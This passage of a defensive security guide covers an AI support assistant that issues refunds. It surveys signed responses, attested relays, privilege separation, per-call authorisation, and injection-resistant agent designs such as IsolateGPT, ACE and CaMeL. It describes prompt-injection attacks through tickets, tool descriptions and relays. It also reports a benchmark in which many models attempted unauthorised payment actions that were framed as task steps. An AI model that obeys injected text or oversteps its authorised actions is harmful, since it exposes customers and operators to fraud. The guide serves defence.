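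where *s* is the session, *t* is the turn, *q* is the request, *c* is the part of the response that the agent will execute, κ puts each into standard form and *H* is the hash function. If the relay changes the account number in a refund call, *H*(κ(*c*)) changes and the shim rejects the call. The session and turn numbers stop the relay from reusing a genuine refund call from an earlier conversation.

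The relay could remove the signature, so the shim must be configured in advance to require one on this provider's responses and to check it with the right key. This information can come directly from the provider's website or from the shim's own installer, but not through the relay.

The signature doesn't cover ordinary text, so a relay could alter the case summary that a member of staff reads before approving a £900 refund without touching any tool call. To protect the summary, the shop would need to switch on an optional part of sign-c that encrypts the body of each message between the shim and the gateway.

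In tests, sign-c rejected every tampered response and accepted all 694 honest ones. It added about 3 milliseconds to each call, or 0.0167% of the model's median response time of almost 18 seconds. The overhead would still be negligible for a one-second response, at about 0.3%.

The finding of no false rejections is less certain to hold for other relays. The tests covered reordered fields and changes in spacing, but not responses that a relay reassembles from a stream or translates between providers' formats, and ordinary relays may do both.

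Luo and colleagues also ran the signing gateway themselves. In real use, the provider would have to run it, because a relay operator who controlled the gateway could sign false responses. No major provider appears to sign its responses yet. The team found that providers attach nothing an agent could use to verify where a tool call came from, and proposed a standard header for such signatures. Until providers adopt something similar, the shop can't get this protection, and its simplest alternative is to connect directly to the provider.

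### Relays in attested hardware

If the shop wants to keep using a relay, it could choose one that can prove what software it is running. Xie, Wu and colleagues built one, called AEGIS, that needs no help from the model provider (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026).

AEGIS handles messages inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the administrator. In a process called attestation, the hardware calculates a hash of the program in the enclave and signs a statement containing the hash. A verifier on the customer's side sends a message only after checking that the hash belongs to an approved program and that the encrypted connection ends inside that enclave.

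The program in the enclave forwards messages unchanged to a fixed list of providers. Billing, login and the choice of provider account stay outside, where the operator can manage them without seeing messages. This keeps the trusted program to 851 lines of code, which a customer could realistically read. The relay adds about 6 milliseconds per request. It blocked all four kinds of attack in the researchers' tests: altered tool calls, substituted packages, attacks that wait for a trigger, and theft of secrets from messages.

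Unlike the signatures in sign-c, AEGIS protects the whole response, including the text of a case summary. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages and can refuse to forward them. The protection also depends on several other parties.

| What the customer has to trust | What could happen if that trust is misplaced |
|---|---|
| The enclave hardware and the key that signs its statements | An attacker reads messages inside the enclave or forges proof that the approved program is running |
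| The verifier on the customer's side | It sends messages to an unapproved relay |
| The review of the program and the process that builds it | The approved program is itself malicious |
| The authorities that issue website certificates | An impostor receives messages meant for the provider |
| The model provider | It returns a malicious response, which the relay faithfully delivers |

Xie and colleagues suggest that customers could ask a coding agent to review the program. In a trial with ten deliberate violations, one agent found eight and another found all ten. A dishonest operator could write comments that mislead the agent, as in the demonstrations against AI code review, so a person should also read the program's 851 lines.

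### Where the check has to run

Both sign-c and AEGIS protect messages between the shop's server and the provider. The telemetry library handles messages after they arrive, so whether a signature check affects the library depends on where the shop performs it.

Suppose the provider signs a call to refund £90 to a customer's account, and the orchestration library verifies the signature inside the assistant's process. After the check succeeds, the telemetry library changes the account number, and the assistant sends the altered refund to the payment service. The telemetry library could also replace the verification function with one that always reports success.

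Moving the verifier into a separate program on the same server protects the verifier's code, provided the library can't write to that program's files or memory. But the verifier then passes the approved refund call back to the assistant's process, where the library can still change it.

The check has to run beside the component that carries out the refund. The shop could create a small refund service that runs outside the assistant's process and is the only component with the payment key. The assistant would pass it the model's signed tool calls, and the service would verify the signature and issue the refund from the same copy it had checked. The telemetry library could delay or discard the call but not alter it. The service would also have to record which calls it had already used, or the library could submit a genuine refund call twice.

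| Where the check runs | Stops a relay that alters the call | Stops a library that alters the call | Stops a library that alters the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the assistant's process | Yes, if every library there is honest | No | No |
| In a separate program that returns the call to the assistant | Yes | No | No |
| In the service that issues the refund | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column is the same in every row because a valid signature shows only that the model produced the call. If the telemetry library adds a false account number to a ticket, the model may call for a refund to that account, and the provider will sign the call. Signing the outgoing prompt doesn't help if the library changes the ticket first, because the shim will then sign the altered version.

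The refund service therefore also needs to get the destination account from a source that the library can't change. For a customer with an expired card, the payment company could collect the new account number on its own web page and send it directly to the refund service. The service would then refuse refunds to any other account, regardless of any tampering with the conversation. With that check in place, a provider's signature would add only a modest benefit, by ruling out refunds that the model never requested.

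## Separating privileges between components

The refund service runs outside the assistant's process, which keeps the payment key away from the telemetry library. This is an example of privilege separation, which means splitting a system into parts that each have only the access they need. The shop could also apply it to the libraries inside one program, to whole programs, or to the models that plan an agent's work and read untrusted text.

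### Separation inside one program

Ordinary Python and Node.js packages share their program's memory as well as its permissions. In Python, the telemetry library can get a list of the program's live objects from the interpreter and search it for a key, even without a reference to the object that holds the key.

Some JavaScript tools restrict packages without moving them to another process. Hardened JavaScript freezes the language's built-in objects so that one package can't alter functions the others rely on. It can also run each package in a compartment that contains only the functions and modules a policy grants. A package that formats dates then couldn't open a file or a network connection. However, it could still run forever and stall the program, or misuse any object that another package passes to it. The restrictions also don't apply to compiled machine-code add-ons.

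Mir, a research system for Node.js, sets finer permissions by controlling which fields of the surrounding objects each library may read, write or execute. The shop could let the telemetry library read the model client's version number but not replace its send function. Somebody still has to check these permissions, because a tool that works them out by analysing an already malicious library may grant whatever the malicious code uses.

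Node.js also has permission flags that limit access to files, child processes and native add-ons. The flags apply to the whole process, so if the assistant has to read its settings file, every package it loads can read that file too. The Node.js project describes the flags as a seat belt for trusted code and promises no protection against malicious code.

WebAssembly isolates code more strictly. A WebAssembly module has its own block of memory and can call only the functions the host program supplies, so a text formatter that receives and returns a string can't read the payment key. The shop would need a version of the library compiled for WebAssembly, and many Python packages with compiled parts would need porting first. Copying data in and out of the module would also take time.

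All these methods can remove access that a library doesn't need. They help less with the orchestration library, because any policy that lets it assemble prompts also lets it assemble malicious ones.

### Separate processes and containers

The operating system enforces the boundary between processes, whatever language their code is written in. The shop could run the telemetry library in a process with its own user account and send it only counts, response times and error codes. The library would then never receive a prompt, and it couldn't replace functions in the assistant. The shop would have to write and maintain the few lines of code that send this data.

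A container adds a separate view of the file system and the network, but most containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that code inside the container can attack this kernel and take over the machine. It recommends a virtual machine with its own kernel, which often adds little delay compared with the time a model takes to respond. gVisor, which handles system calls in a separate program, is a compromise with potentially weaker guarantees than a virtual machine.

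An ordinary container is probably enough for the telemetry library to start with, since an attacker would need a kernel flaw to escape it. A virtual machine makes more sense for a coding agent, which runs code that nobody has reviewed.

### Keys and connections outside the process

A credential broker is a separate program that holds keys for an application. The assistant sends a request without a key, and the broker adds the key and forwards the request. NVIDIA suggests starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and having a broker provide short-lived tokens for the current task. A broker that adds the key itself gives more protection, because the process never holds a token that could be stolen.

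A broker prevents a malicious library from copying the provider key and using it elsewhere later. But the library can still send requests through the broker, which will add the key to them. A broker for payments therefore also has to decide which requests to forward, as the refund service does.

Egress control limits the addresses a process may contact. The shop's assistant needs to reach the broker, the refund service, the ticket plugin and the telemetry process, and a proxy outside the assistant can block all other connections. NVIDIA also recommends restricting DNS lookups to trusted servers, because malware can hide stolen data in the names it looks up. An allowlist of addresses would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM versions from uploading credentials, unless somebody had approved the attacker's address.

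A malicious library can still steal data through an approved address. It could send customers' messages to the model provider with the attacker's API key, and the attacker could retrieve them from his account. The broker can prevent this by discarding any key that the assistant supplies and adding the shop's. Ticket replies are harder to control because the assistant needs the connection that sends them. If the attacker is also a customer, a library could put other people's details in the reply to his ticket.

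### The missing check in agent frameworks

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse: capability gating, which determines which tools a model may call, and per-call authorisation, which determines whether a particular user may make a particular call with particular arguments. For example, giving the assistant a refund tool does not establish whether a particular user may issue a particular refund.

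By default, LangChain and LlamaIndex have only capability gating. LangChain's callbacks can observe a call, but their return values don't block it. A 2026 study found that the public code of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, also has only capability gating. The toolkit lets developers limit the available actions and use restricted keys, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and payment reference that the model chose. Stripe's remote server may make further checks, which the study did not cover.

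In a demonstration on a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it. In a companion benchmark of 27 models, he presented unauthorised actions as necessary steps in the user's task. On average, flagship models attempted these actions in 19% of cases, and cheaper models suited to high-volume work did so in 60%. Individual models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never attempted them, to gpt-4o-mini, which attempted them every time.

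His remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that checks each call before the tool runs:

1. It refuses any tool that the operator's policy doesn't list.
2. It refuses restricted arguments, such as account numbers, that aren't in an approved set.
3. It requires payment amounts to be finite numbers between zero and a limit.
4. For actions such as payments, it can require a trusted idempotency key, a code that lets a service recognise a repeated request.
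5. If anything goes wrong during the check, it refuses the call.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 hand-written attempts to evade it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and tried again. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. These tests were small and were run by the tool's own author. An earlier version accepted an amount of NaN ("not a number") because it checked whether the amount was greater than the limit, which is always false for NaN. The third step now checks that the amount is within the permitted range, which rejects NaN.

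The policy must not come from a model, even indirectly, or an injected instruction could change the rule as well as the call. For a refund of amount *a* on order *o* to destination *d*, requested for customer *u*, the shop might use this rule:

allow ⇔ owner(*o*) = *u*, 0 < *a* ≤ min(£100, unrefunded(*o*)), and *d* ∈ *D*(*u*).

Here unrefunded(*o*) is the part of the order's price that the shop hasn't yet returned, and *D*(*u*) is the set of accounts the payment company has confirmed for the customer. The customer's identity has to come from the login service, not from an argument the model filled in.

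Mellafe Zuvic says such a check can run inside the application, beside it or in a central gateway, provided every call passes through it. In his own tests he ran it inside the application, which is adequate against a content attacker. The shop should put it in the refund service, where a malicious library can't bypass it.

### Approving a call rather than a tool

Refunds over £100 need a person's approval, which should cover the exact arguments of the call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows why with an agent that answers email. Alice approves the agent's next use of its send tool, expecting it to send a reply she has read. The model first obeys a malicious email and sends out her private data, which uses up the approval, so the agent can't send her reply. If she had approved the exact message, the monitor that checks the agent's calls would have blocked the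 call that sent her data.

Exact approval still leaks a little information. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call goes through and the reply arrives one step early, so an attacker who can time messages learns that the two match. The shop can probably ignore this case, but it shows that a security proof depends on what the attacker can observe.

Dongol also analyses a stricter method. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could misuse. He proves that this prevents additional leaks through injected calls, whatever the injected text contains. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model's decision to obey doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. Withdrawing the tools after the agent has read both the email and a secret is too late to prevent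 these leaks.

The shop's assistant could give up access to other customers' orders before it reads a ticket, but it can't give up its refund tool, because refunds depend on what tickets contain. Dongol checked his proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle, but they assume an honest planner, monitor and interpreter, and don't cover poisoned tool descriptions.

### NVIDIA's guidance for coding agents

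Unlike a support assistant, which uses a few known tools, a coding agent writes and runs its own commands. A list of permitted commands gives little protection, because a permitted program can start a forbidden one and the agent's software can't monitor what happens after that. NVIDIA therefore wants the limits enforced by the operating system, which controls every process in the sandbox, however it started.

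The guidance treats three controls as mandatory:

- Block connections except to known addresses.
- Block writes outside the project folder. A changed shell startup file, for example, would run the next time the developer opened a terminal.
- Block the agent from changing configuration files, including instruction files, wherever they are.

It also recommends blocking unnecessary reads outside the project and rebuilding the sandbox regularly, so that old keys and code don't accumulate. The sandbox should include the editor, hooks and local MCP servers, because many products isolate only the agent's shell commands. Users should approve each exception separately. If the software saves a developer's approval for one change to the shell startup file, an attacker can later change the file again without new approval.

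NVIDIA designed these controls for prompt injection and based them on its red team's experience rather than a published experiment. They should work equally well against a malicious package inside the sandbox, because the operating system limits the package's code and the agent's commands in the same way. They don't address harmful output. In NVIDIA's attack on Codex, for example, the delay reached the developers in an ordinary pull request, which a coding agent has to be able to create.

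### One environment for each plugin

IsolateGPT (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) runs each plugin, or "app", in an isolated process with its own memory and its own instance of a language model. A central hub chooses an app for the user's request and passes it the data it needs. If that app needs another one, it sends a request through the hub in a fixed format, and the user must approve the exchange unless she has already given lasting permission.

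The operating system limits each process's memory, processor time and system calls. An app can make network requests only to its own root domain, so a ticket plugin from example.com could not contact an attacker's server on another domain. Sending data out also requires the user's permission. However, the user can grant this permission permanently, and the app could then send data it had received to its author.

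Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on an otherwise similar system without isolation, using a 2023 version of GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, where the user saw a warning. Those attacks could succeed only if the user ignored the warning, and the experiment did not test how real users would respond.

Isolation did not reduce the system's accuracy on tasks involving apps, but it made the system slower. The added delay was under 30% for about three-quarters of requests. Tasks that needed several apps to work together took 49 seconds on average instead of 25, even though the tests granted permissions automatically. In a sample of requests, model costs were 1.85 times as high.

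Text can still cross the boundary between processes. In one of IsolateGPT's tests, a malicious ride-hailing app failed to add $10 to a competitor's fare. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) later reported in *ACE* that a similar attack worked. The malicious app returned instructions that its own model repeated word for word, and the hub's model then reported an inflated fare for the competitor. Another app's output made the hub stop before it had consulted both services. A malicious description caused the planner to leave out the competitor.

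### Planning before reading untrusted text

Li and colleagues designed ACE to resist both malicious descriptions and malicious results:

1. A model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It invents the apps it needs, such as a document loader and a summariser, without knowing which ones are installed.
2. A second model matches these imaginary apps to installed ones. It judges each possible pair separately, so one app's description can't exclude another app.
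3. A program checks whether the plan would send data to an app without permission to receive it. For example, it rejects a plan that passes bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data.
4. Each app runs in a container with limited permissions. The system treats its output as a value of a fixed type, such as a number or string, and never adds it to the prompt of a planning model.

In 1,054 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, no attack caused ACE to call the attacker's app. ACE also stopped the three attacks that had worked on IsolateGPT. However, its best combination of models completed only 75.2% of users' tasks, often because the second model couldn't match the plan to the right app. ACE relies on the user to label sensitive information correctly, and its threat model excludes attacks that break out of a container.

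CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues developed in 2025, lets a model read untrusted text but gives that model no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system based on it, explains the design. A privileged model reads the trusted request and writes a program. An interpreter runs the program and calls a second, quarantined model whenever it needs to extract something from untrusted text. The refund program might look like this:

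```
ticket  = read_ticket(ticket_id)
account = quarantined_model("Find the new account number", ticket)
refund(order_id, amount, account)
```

A malicious ticket can change the value of `account`, but it can't add another line to the program. The interpreter also tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before the interpreter calls the refund tool, a policy checks these tags and can refuse an account number that came from a ticket. In a similar email example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an injected instruction couldn't change the message's subject or body, and the recipient's address kept its untrusted label because the quarantined model had taken it from an untrusted email.

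This protection has practical drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter its content. *AutoDojo* (2026) included attacks adapted to the defence in its tests, and attacks on CaMeL succeeded in fewer than 7% of cases with each model. But agents using CaMeL completed fewer than 70% of ordinary tasks even without an attack.

CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns, because the privileged model writes its program before it sees any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats this as modest extra documentation. But if the ticket plugin's author is malicious and supplies that documentation, his text reaches the privileged model, so the shop should write the descriptions itself.

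ACE and CaMeL both treat the user's request as trusted, which suits a personal assistant better than a shop, where the user is a customer who might be the attacker. The shop's planning model should therefore start from the shop's own instruction to handle a refund ticket and treat the customer's words as untrusted data. The quarantined model could still wrongly classify a parcel as missing based on a ticket, so the refund service has to check the claim against delivery records.

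### Capabilities that a compiler checks

A compiler can also enforce limits on an agent before its code runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system in which the agent writes short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools directly. In these programs, a capability is an object that grants access to a resource such as a file or the network. The compiler records which capabilities each function can use and rejects code that uses any other.

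To protect private data, TACIT puts it in a container called Classified. Agent code can transform what is inside only with this operation:

map : Classified[*T*] × (*T* → *U*) → Classified[*U*].

The arrow from *T* to *U* stands for a pure function, one that can't write files, contact the network or use any other capability. An agent could therefore compare two confidential contracts and have an isolated model summarise the differences, but the contracts and the summary would stay inside the Classified container, which only someone with a separate permission could open.

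IsolateGPT and ACE trust the models that do the planning, but TACIT treats the agent's main model as a possible attacker that may even write malicious code deliberately. Odersky and colleagues report that models could write code in this form without significant loss in task performance, and that the compiler reliably blocked leaks and harmful side effects.

In principle, the same compiler could restrict a third-party library if the library's source followed the same rules as the agent's code. Those rules exclude unchecked type conversions and other ways of hiding a capability. Most existing libraries were not written for this experimental form of Scala. Developers can mark a library as safe without the compiler's proof, but a malicious library marked this way would escape the restrictions.

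### When the trusted part imports the malicious library

Suppose the telemetry library runs inside the program that is supposed to enforce the limits. Every one of these designs then fails.

| System | What has to be honest | What the library could do there |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | The check and its policy | Skip the check or approve the attacker's account |
| IsolateGPT | The hub | Approve a request without asking the user |
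| ACE | The planners and the program that starts containers | Rewrite the plan or give an app extra permissions |
| CaMeL | The privileged model, interpreter and policies | Mark an account number from a ticket as trusted |
| TACIT | The compiler, capability library and runtime | Open a connection without a capability |

The figures for blocked attacks don't measure this risk, because the attackers in those tests could not run code in the trusted part. The risk is realistic, since IsolateGPT is built with LangChain and a malicious LangChain dependency that the hub loads would have the hub's access.

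Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, is unusually explicit about what his system for controlling long-running agents has to trust. It relies on the Python interpreter, the modules its operator has accepted, the database, the operating system and the person who approves actions. If the operator enables the desktop interface, all of that interface's dependencies must be trusted too. Zhang warns that a local MCP server runs as native code under the host's account. The system allowed no unauthorised actions in his tests of 33 tasks, but this is little evidence of what would happen if an accepted module were malicious.

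A malicious library can do less damage if it runs in an isolated component. A library inside one of IsolateGPT's app processes or ACE's app containers can misuse that app's data and permissions, but it has to exploit a flaw in the sandbox to reach anything else.

### Which components to keep small

The shop should keep a component small, run it separately and review it closely if the component does any of the following:

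- It holds a credential that could cause serious harm.
- It decides whether an action may go ahead.
- It supplies the facts for that decision, such as the customer's identity or the source of an account number.
- It creates the sandbox for another component or controls its network access.

For the shop, these are the refund service, the credential broker, the login service, the order records, the network proxy and the program that starts containers. They should import as few libraries as possible, and none of them should load the orchestration or telemetry library. The shop can then let the assistant use a large framework while assuming that the framework might be malicious.

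This also makes careful review practical. If the components on this list need only ten packages in total, reviewing every monthly release takes 3 hours and 20 minutes instead of the 67 hours for all 200. Large programs such as the operating system and the database remain in the trusted computing base, and the shop has to rely on their developers and on timely security updates.

Let *G* be the set of actions that these components permit. If nothing can bypass them, a malicious library elsewhere can use its own access or manipulate the model, but either way

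*R* ∪ *M* ⊆ *G*.

*G* still contains harmful actions. An attacker could place a real order, receive the goods and open a ticket claiming the parcel never came. If a library or plugin helps him get a £90 refund to his own card, the customer, amount and account will all be correct. Checking delivery records would expose some of these claims, but not a false complaint that the goods arrived broken. The library could also give customers wrong advice, reveal private details in ticket replies or block refunds.

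A total limit caps the financial loss. If the refund service pays at most £2,000 a day without human approval and the shop takes three days to notice the fraud, the attacker can take no more than £6,000 through automatic refunds. Lowering the limit reduces that amount, but on busy days more customers will have to wait for staff to approve their refunds.

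## A worked example, from component list to incident response

The shop now has more possible controls than a small team can add at once. To decide which to add first, it can score the worst that each component could do in the original design, where both libraries share a process with the payment key.

### Scoring the components

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) gives high priority to ranking risks by likelihood and impact. A simple way to do this is to give each component a number from 1 to 5 for the chance *c* of an attack through it, another for the harm *h*, and multiply them:

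*s* = *c* × *h*.

The numbers in this example are assumed. The telemetry library and its dependencies account for 20 of the assistant's 200 packages, and the other 180 run in the same process.

| Component | Worst action | Chance | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other 180 packages | Steal the payment key, make £100 refunds to any account and copy every ticket | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Telemetry library | Steal the payment key, make £100 refunds to any account and copy every ticket | 2 | 5 | 10 |
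| Relay | Write refund calls into responses, copy every message and use the provider key | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Ticket plugin | Invent tickets that lead the model to pay the attacker, and collect customers' details | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The relay scores lower for harm than a library because it loses its access to refunds when the shop disconnects it, whereas a stolen payment key works until somebody revokes it. The plugin scores lowest because the model may not follow the plugin's instructions. A relay is still an attractive target. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by Mozilla.ai, argues that software connecting applications to models is unusually valuable to attackers because it holds the keys for every provider in use. Mozilla.ai offers a rival to LiteLLM, but the theft of credentials through LiteLLM supports the post's argument.

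The scores depend on what a component can reach, not on how important its job is. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four other countries, describes a hypothetical case similar to the shop's. A company adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, and grants it broad access at startup. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent keeps relying on its earlier authorisation decisions, the attacker can use a scheduling tool to manage customers' accounts, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

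### Choosing the controls

The shop can rank each control by the points it removes per day of work:

priority = (*S*<sub>before</sub> − *S*<sub>after</sub>) / *d*,

where *S* is the sum of all the components' scores and *d* is the number of days. The total starts at 39. The table applies the controls in order, since each one changes what the next can remove. The effort and the points are again assumptions.

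| Control | Days | Points removed | Points per day | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period and a lockfile with hashes | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | Malicious code that stays dormant for longer than the wait |
| Daily refund total, set by the payment company | 0.5 | 7 | 14 | Theft up to the total, and theft of data |
| Direct connection to the model provider | 1 | 6 | 6 | A malicious or compromised provider |
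| The shop's own tool descriptions, with tickets in the tool role | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | False facts and persuasive text in tickets |
| Telemetry in a separate process that receives only counts | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | False counts |
| Refund service with confirmed accounts, credential broker and egress control | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | Refunds that satisfy the rules, and data sent through approved connections |

These steps reduce the total from 39 to 6. With the direct connection, the shop can no longer switch easily between models. If it can't give that up, a relay in attested hardware would be the next best choice, though it takes more work to set up.

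Ranking controls by points per day favours small jobs, so the shop shouldn't stop when that figure gets low. Until it builds the refund service, any of the 180 packages left in the process can still take the payment key. The shop could finish the four quickest controls in under three days and then start on the refund service.

ASD's ACSC and its partners go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Automatic refunds as originally designed hardly qualify. The shop could follow the advice strictly by letting the assistant draft refunds and having staff issue every one, or make automatic refunds less risky by limiting them.

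### The chance of a malicious release

A rough calculation helps to judge the chance of an attack through the 180 packages. Assume that each one has a 0.1% chance per year of publishing a malicious release that the assistant would install, and that these events are independent. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999<sup>180</sup> ≈ 16.5%.

If a waiting period avoids 80% of such releases, the chance for each package falls to 0.02%, and the chance of at least one becomes

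1 − 0.9998<sup>180</sup> ≈ 3.5%.

Some evidence supports the 80%. William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in November 2025, found that eight of the ten supply-chain attacks he examined had a window of opportunity shorter than a week, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). Ten attacks are a small sample, and attackers may learn to wait. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) doubts that waiting periods are effective, though a short wait would have stopped both the LiteLLM and the Telnyx attacks. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends a minimum release age of seven days in *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), its alert about an attack on a popular JavaScript library for web requests.

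The 0.1% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.01% per package, the chance of at least one malicious release is 1.8%, and at 1% it is 84%. The calculation is more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how often the shop will have an incident.

Independence is also unrealistic, because attackers use what they steal from one project to attack the next. Datadog Security Labs found that a day after TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a worm was stealing npm tokens, working out which packages each token could publish, and releasing malicious versions of them. It hit 28 packages under one publisher's name and 16 under another's. The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 spread in a similar way, infecting more than 500 packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

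Suppose the 180 packages belong to 60 publishers with three each, and whoever takes over a publisher's account attacks all three. If the chance for each account is 0.1%, the chance of at least one malicious release is

1 − 0.999<sup>60</sup> ≈ 5.8%.

This is lower than 16.5%, but each attack now brings three malicious packages instead of one, so the average is still 0.18 malicious packages per year. If attacks are linked, the shop should therefore expect bad years to be rarer but worse. It should also redo its threat model assuming that several components are malicious at once. For example, if the relay company runs LiteLLM and the shop's orchestration library depends on it, one malicious LiteLLM release could compromise both.

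The calculation leaves out the relay, the ticket plugin and the shop's build tools. It doesn't cover honest mistakes either, and Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* points out that an unintentional flaw in a published package will pass any waiting period. The calculation also doesn't show how much an attack would cost.

### Limiting the loss

A refund tool with no limit can pay out everything in the shop's payment account. The original limit of £100 per refund does little to prevent this, because nothing restricts the number of refunds. A program that issues a £100 refund every second would take £6,000 in a minute.

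Now suppose the refund service keeps its daily total of £2,000 and also pays each customer at most £150 in any 30 days. If an attacker controls *k* customer accounts and the shop notices after *t* days, with *t* no more than 30, he can collect at most

min(£150*k*, £2,000*t*).

With one account he gets £150. To take £6,000 in three days, he would need 40 accounts, each with real orders to refund and a confirmed account to receive the money.

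The shop can lose more than the attacker gains. A malicious library could request refunds that genuine customers never asked for, and the money would go to those customers. Only the daily total limits this damage. The attacker could also use up the total every morning, so that honest customers have to wait for staff. An alert at £1,000 would give the shop some warning.

The running totals have to be stored outside the assistant's process, because a library inside it could reset them. The refund service should also check and update the totals in a single step. Otherwise, it could check two simultaneous requests against the same remaining £100 and pay both.

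These limits don't cover refunds that staff approve, and they don't protect customers' data. The order system can similarly limit how much data is exposed by returning only the current customer's orders and capping lookups per hour.

### Testing the controls with a harmless library

The shop can write a small, harmless test library that attempts the same actions as a malicious one. It should install this library as a transitive dependency in a copy of the system that uses fake customer data and the payment company's test mode.

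| What the test library does | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Searches environment variables, files and its own process's memory for a dummy key, which the shop has stored where the refund service keeps the real one | The library doesn't find the key |
| Sends a short message to an address that the shop owns but hasn't approved | Neither the message nor a DNS lookup for the address arrives, and the proxy raises an alert |
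| Adds a meaningless marker to the system prompt | The check outside the process stops the request before it reaches the provider |
| Changes the account number in a refund call | The refund service refuses the call and raises an alert, and the test account shows no payment |

The team should first run the library in a copy of the original design, with the dummy key where the assistant used to keep the real one. All four attempts should succeed there. If one fails, the library is probably faulty, and a pass in the new design would not show that its defences work.

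Some of the library's changes will probably get through even when every control works. If the library puts its marker in a ticket instead of the system prompt, the request will reach the provider. If it changes a refund from £5 to £6 on a £20 order, the refund service will pay because its rule allows £6. The team should test both changes and record the results as accepted risks.

Similar stand-ins can test the other components. A test plugin can change one word of a tool description after approval, and the assistant should refuse to load it. The shop can run its own relay that changes an account number in a response, and the refund service should reject the call.

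A second dummy key can stay in the live assistant's environment as an alarm. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) call such bait a honeytoken. Legitimate code does not need the key, so any attempt to use it means somebody has stolen it. The alarm works only if the service that receives the key reports the attempt to the shop.

The tests are worth repeating after each monthly update. NIST also gives high priority to learning from security exercises, including joint ones with suppliers. So the shop could ask the plugin's author and the relay company how, and how quickly, they would report a compromise.

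### Responding to a compromised dependency

Suppose a security notice on Thursday names a malicious version of a library that the assistant has been running since Monday.

The shop should first isolate the assistant by disconnecting its server from the network. The server should stay switched on, because shutting it down would erase the memory that investigators need. The shop should also pause automatic refunds at the payment company and hold any refund awaiting approval, since the assistant may have written a false summary. Staff can answer tickets by hand in the meantime. The shop should also isolate developers' machines and build servers that installed the library. CISA's alert about Shai-Hulud advises checking lockfiles for affected packages, including those deep in the dependency tree, and looking for copies in package caches.

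Next, the team preserves the evidence. CISA's playbooks recommend capturing disk and memory images, and collecting all evidence before removing the malware. The shop also needs the installed package, the lockfile, and the complete prompts and tool descriptions. It needs the records held by the provider, the broker, the proxy and the refund service too, which the library couldn't edit. NIST also recommends protecting the integrity of the evidence and recording where it came from, so the team should store copies where the assistant's credentials don't work.

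Then the team rotates credentials, revoking the old ones and issuing replacements. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* advises treating every secret the affected environment could access as exposed and rotating it immediately. Datadog Security Labs recommends starting with credentials that can publish code, reach build systems, read shared secrets or create infrastructure. For a temporary build job, CISA's Axios alert advises replacing every secret the job received, even without proof that the malware read it.

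CISA's playbooks list both revoking credentials and preserving evidence under containment, so two people can do them at the same time. Someone working alone should revoke an exposed payment key before making any forensic images. The Hades malware is an exception to revoking first, because it can delete the user's files when a stolen GitHub token is revoked. In every case, responders should create new credentials on a clean machine and keep them off the affected server, or the attacker may get those as well.

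The fourth step is to rebuild the assistant from a clean image made before Monday, with the lockfile from that date. Going back to the library's previous version isn't enough. The malicious Axios releases installed a second package, which downloaded a program for controlling the machine remotely, and the malicious LiteLLM versions left a background program behind. A backup from Tuesday could also put the malware back, and NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them.

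A clean image doesn't remove instructions that the attacker has stored as data, so the team should look for them before reconnecting the assistant. The team compares instruction files, prompt templates and tool descriptions with approved copies, and deletes any notes the assistant has saved since Monday. It also checks the documents that the assistant retrieves and the histories of open conversations, because their text will enter new prompts. General incident guidance rarely covers these places, but the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample procedures for prompt injection, attacks on an agent's memory and poisoned retrieval. On developers' machines, the team should also search agent settings and editor tasks in every branch of a project.

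Finally, the team reviews what the assistant did between Monday's installation and Thursday's isolation. The team compares each refund with the customer's order, the delivery record and the confirmed account, and checks the replies for wrong advice or other customers' details. If a coding agent worked in an affected environment, somebody should also review its code changes and any software released from that environment.

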